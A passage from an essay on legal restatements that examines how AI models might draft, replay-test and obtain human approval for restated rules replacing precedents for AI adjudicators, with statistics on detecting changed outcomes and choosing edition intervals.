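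Even the Institute's labels suggest the boundary is thin. It publishes its recommendations to legislatures and agencies as Principles rather than Restatements. The liability insurance project began as Principles, but according to The ALI Adviser, the Institute reclassified it as a Restatement because it mainly addressed courts and there was already an established body of law. The Reporters then had to make significant changes to chapters the Institute had already approved.

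The Institute replies in its handbook that a good common-law judge also considers trends, coherence and practical effects, and isn't bound by a precedent that fits badly with the rest of the law. Drafters generally need some support in existing sources and should make changes in small steps. The Institute admits that an unelected body has "no special authority to make major innovations" in public policy.

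That seems a reasonable defence as long as courts can ignore the restatement. A judge who prefers the other side's rule can still find and follow the cases that support it. But if the institution retires those cases when the restatement takes effect, judges no longer have that option. The restatement then works as legislation and needs the kind of approval that legislation gets.

### Can a model write a restatement?

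In *The Restatement (Artificial) of Torts*, Doyle (2023) had GPT-4 try to draft a Restatement of tort law. The software gave the model cases on one legal issue, and the model reduced each to a brief containing the facts, decision and reasoning. To draft a rule, the model retrieved the relevant briefs and followed instructions based on the American Law Institute's handbook. Doyle then compared the results with the human-written Restatements.

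Where courts broadly agreed, the model's rules were virtually identical to the human ones. This match is weak evidence of the model's ability, because the Restatements are famous texts that GPT-4 had very probably seen in training. Where courts disagreed, the model needed instructions about how to choose. Telling it to follow the majority, the recent trend or the most influential courts sometimes produced quite different rules. The main objection to human Restatements therefore also applies to the model's, except that the choice may be made in a prompt that no member votes on.

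*Legal Rule Induction* tested a method in which a model drafts rules from a group of five to ten Chinese cases, checks whether each rule applies to more than half of them, and drafts more rules for whatever the surviving ones don't cover. The researchers were especially interested in "implicit" rules, which courts follow although no statute contains them. DeepSeek-V3 found 48% of these rules when it drafted in a single step and 65% with the checking loop. But the share of all its drafted rules that were correct fell from 63% to 57%. Newer models would probably do better, but a restatement with even one wrong rule in 20 would be dangerous if it replaced the cases.

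The paper's example of an implicit rule is more worrying than the scores. Chinese courts often sentence men more harshly than women for comparable offences, although no statute requires it. A model that faithfully describes what adjudicators do could turn such a bias into an official rule, though a written rule would at least be easier to notice and reject.

### A restatement cycle at machine speed

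No published proposal seems to cover the whole process for AI adjudicators, so the following sequence combines parts of Justinian's project, the Institute's practice and the drafting experiments.

1. **Fix a cut-off date.** The draft covers only precedents issued by, say, 30 June. Later ones bind as usual and wait for the next edition. This step is new, since Justinian's compilers worked mostly with authors who had been dead for centuries.
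2. **Group the precedents by issue.** *Legal Rule Induction* grouped judgments by the statutory articles they cited. Case law has no article numbers, so software would have to group by factors. It should file a precedent under every issue it touches, to avoid the Digest's mistake about gifts and loans.
3. **Draft a rule for each group.** Doyle's experiment provides the method, and the Institute's handbook provides the duty to flag any departure from the majority.
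4. **Replay past disputes under the draft.** The Institute tests its rules against varied facts, and the loop in *Legal Rule Induction* checks them against the original cases. Having adjudicators decide old disputes again is an extension of both.
5. **Publish every changed outcome.** This goes further than the Institute, which has to explain only its departures from the majority rule.
6. **Obtain approval.** The Institute requires two separate bodies to agree. Justinian simply enacted the text.
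7. **Retire the older cases.** This comes from Justinian, because the Institute leaves the old cases in force. Adjudicators would stop following them, but the archive would keep them.

Suppose there are 40 precedents about buyers who kept quiet when a seller asked a direct question about an important public fact. Sellers won 30 of these cases and buyers won ten. The draft rule requires the buyer to answer unless the seller could easily have found the fact in a public record. When adjudicators replay the 40 disputes under this rule, 36 come out as before. In the other four, the seller originally won but now loses, because anyone could have searched the town's minutes electronically. The institution publishes those four files with an explanation, and sellers can object before the rule takes effect. If the approving body agrees, the one-sentence rule replaces the 40 precedents.

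### What a replay can detect

As with a compressed set of precedents, replaying 3,000 random disputes and finding no changed outcomes would not rule out a true rate of change of 0.1%, or 1,000 outcomes a day. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 would show no changes about 5% of the time (0.999^3000).

A result of exactly zero is also unlikely, because models sometimes decide the same dispute differently the second time. Suppose 2% of outcomes differ whenever an adjudicator decides an old dispute again under the same precedents. About 60 of the 3,000 outcomes would then change before the draft had any effect, and three more changes caused by the draft would be undetectable among them. To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra 0.1% of changed outcomes, the institution would have to replay roughly 300,000 disputes twice, once under the old precedents and once under the draft. That is 600,000 decisions,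 or just over 14 hours of the system's normal work. Replaying that many disputes would be expensive for a human court but is feasible here.

Publishing the results is feasible too. Around 6,300 outcomes would differ under the draft, most of them by chance. Ten people each reading 60 files a day could read them all in about 11 working days.

Random sampling works badly for rare issues. If an issue arises in one dispute in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 3,000 disputes will miss it, in which case that part of the draft would go untested. The institution could instead sample 3,000 disputes from each issue, or replay all of them if there were fewer. For 500 issues, this would take up to 1.5 million replays under the draft alone.

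A restatement sometimes needs to change outcomes. If sellers won 90% of disputes on identical facts and buyers won 10%, any rule that treats those disputes alike must change at least a tenth of the outcomes. The drafters should therefore list their intended changes in advance, so that reviewers can concentrate on the unexpected ones, which are the most likely sign of a badly worded rule.

A replay also can't show how people will respond to the new text. Once buyers must answer direct questions, every seller's agent has a reason to ask "Do you know anything that affects the value?" before every sale. Few of the old files would contain such a routine question. Adjudicators would soon have to decide whether it counts as a direct question.

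### How often should the text change?

Frequent editions keep the number of precedents not yet restated small enough to read, but each edition may change some outcomes by mistake. The table assumes that the institution designates 100 precedents a day, as in the earlier example, and that each edition unintentionally changes 0.1% of outcomes. It also assumes that these mistakes affect disputes at random and that later editions don't reverse them.

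| Time between editions | New precedents by the end of the interval | Days for one person to read them | Outcomes changed by mistake after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 100 | 2 | 31% |
| One month | 3,000 | 51 | 1.2% |
| Three months | 9,100 | 152 | 0.4% |
| One year | 36,500 | 608 | 0.1% |

Daily editions look hopeless on these assumptions. The figure would be much lower if the drafters worked from the archived decisions each time instead of rewriting the previous edition, because errors would be less likely to carry over from one edition to the next. But owners of buying agents would still have to check every day whether their instructions were out of date.

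Very long intervals between editions leave old rules in print after the world has changed, as happened with the Institute's tort rules. They also give people more to read between editions. After ten years, one person would need more than 6,000 working days to read the precedents issued since the last edition, so most people would have to rely on software again.

The time people need to approve each edition probably sets the shortest practical interval between editions. If an approving body can properly debate five rules a day, a text of 1,000 rules takes 200 working days, which is most of a year. If a tenth of the rules change in each edition and the body debates only those, it needs 20 days. A yearly edition of the whole text therefore seems a sensible starting point, with earlier revisions for issues where precedents are accumulating quickly. The revisions could take effect on the same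 fixed dates as any overrulings, so that owners have only one calendar to follow.

### Who can approve it?

If the same model drafts the rules, replays the disputes and recommends approval, its mistakes would pass through all three steps unnoticed. Suppose it treats page 340 of minutes that nobody can search electronically as "easily found in a public record". It would write the rule with that meaning and apply it the same way in the replay. If it had also decided the original disputes that way, no outcomes would change and the test would look perfect, even though a seller reading the published rule would understand it quite differently.

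A partial remedy is to give the text to another company's model that has not seen the drafter's notes. If it decides the old disputes differently, the wording is probably unclear. But different models can share a tendency, as most did when marking the Thai law exams, so their agreement would not show that the rule is good. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) warns that as AI agents do more of the work of producing law, legal doctrine could become more centralised, more brittle and easier for those agents to reshape. A single model that both writes and tests the text replacing all earlier cases seems a clear example of that risk.

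People therefore have to make at least the contested choices, and software can help find them. The institution could have models draft each rule several times, with instructions to favour the majority, the recent trend or the best fit with other rules. Doyle's results suggest that the drafts would mostly agree where the case law is settled and sometimes diverge where it isn't. The approving body could then concentrate on the rules where the drafts diverge or the replay changes outcomes, and check a random sample of the others in case the models all made the same mistake.

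The Institute's experience offers some guidance on who should sit on that body. The Institute's members can overrule its drafters, as they did on consumer contracts, and that is a safeguard. But Gold and Gordon describe how conflicts grew within the Institute as lawyers increasingly specialised in representing one side. Buyers' and sellers' representatives should be able to comment, but giving them the final vote might just reward whichever side recruited more members.

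Because the new text would retire existing law, the final decision arguably belongs to a legislature. Legislatures are slow, but they don't have to debate every rule. In the United States, the Supreme Court sends new rules of federal court procedure to Congress by 1 May, and they can take effect on 1 December unless Congress intervenes. A restatement could follow the same timetable each year. But a legislature may let a text through because nobody there has read it.

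Root's idea of a prima facie statement would make a mistaken approval less harmful. Adjudicators would apply the restated rule by default, but a losing party could use the archived cases to argue that the rule misdescribes them. If 1% of parties tried this, there would be 10,000 challenges a day, so people could hear only a few, perhaps one on each disputed rule. The institution could use the share of those challenges that succeeded to measure the restatement's accuracy without relying on the model that wrote it.
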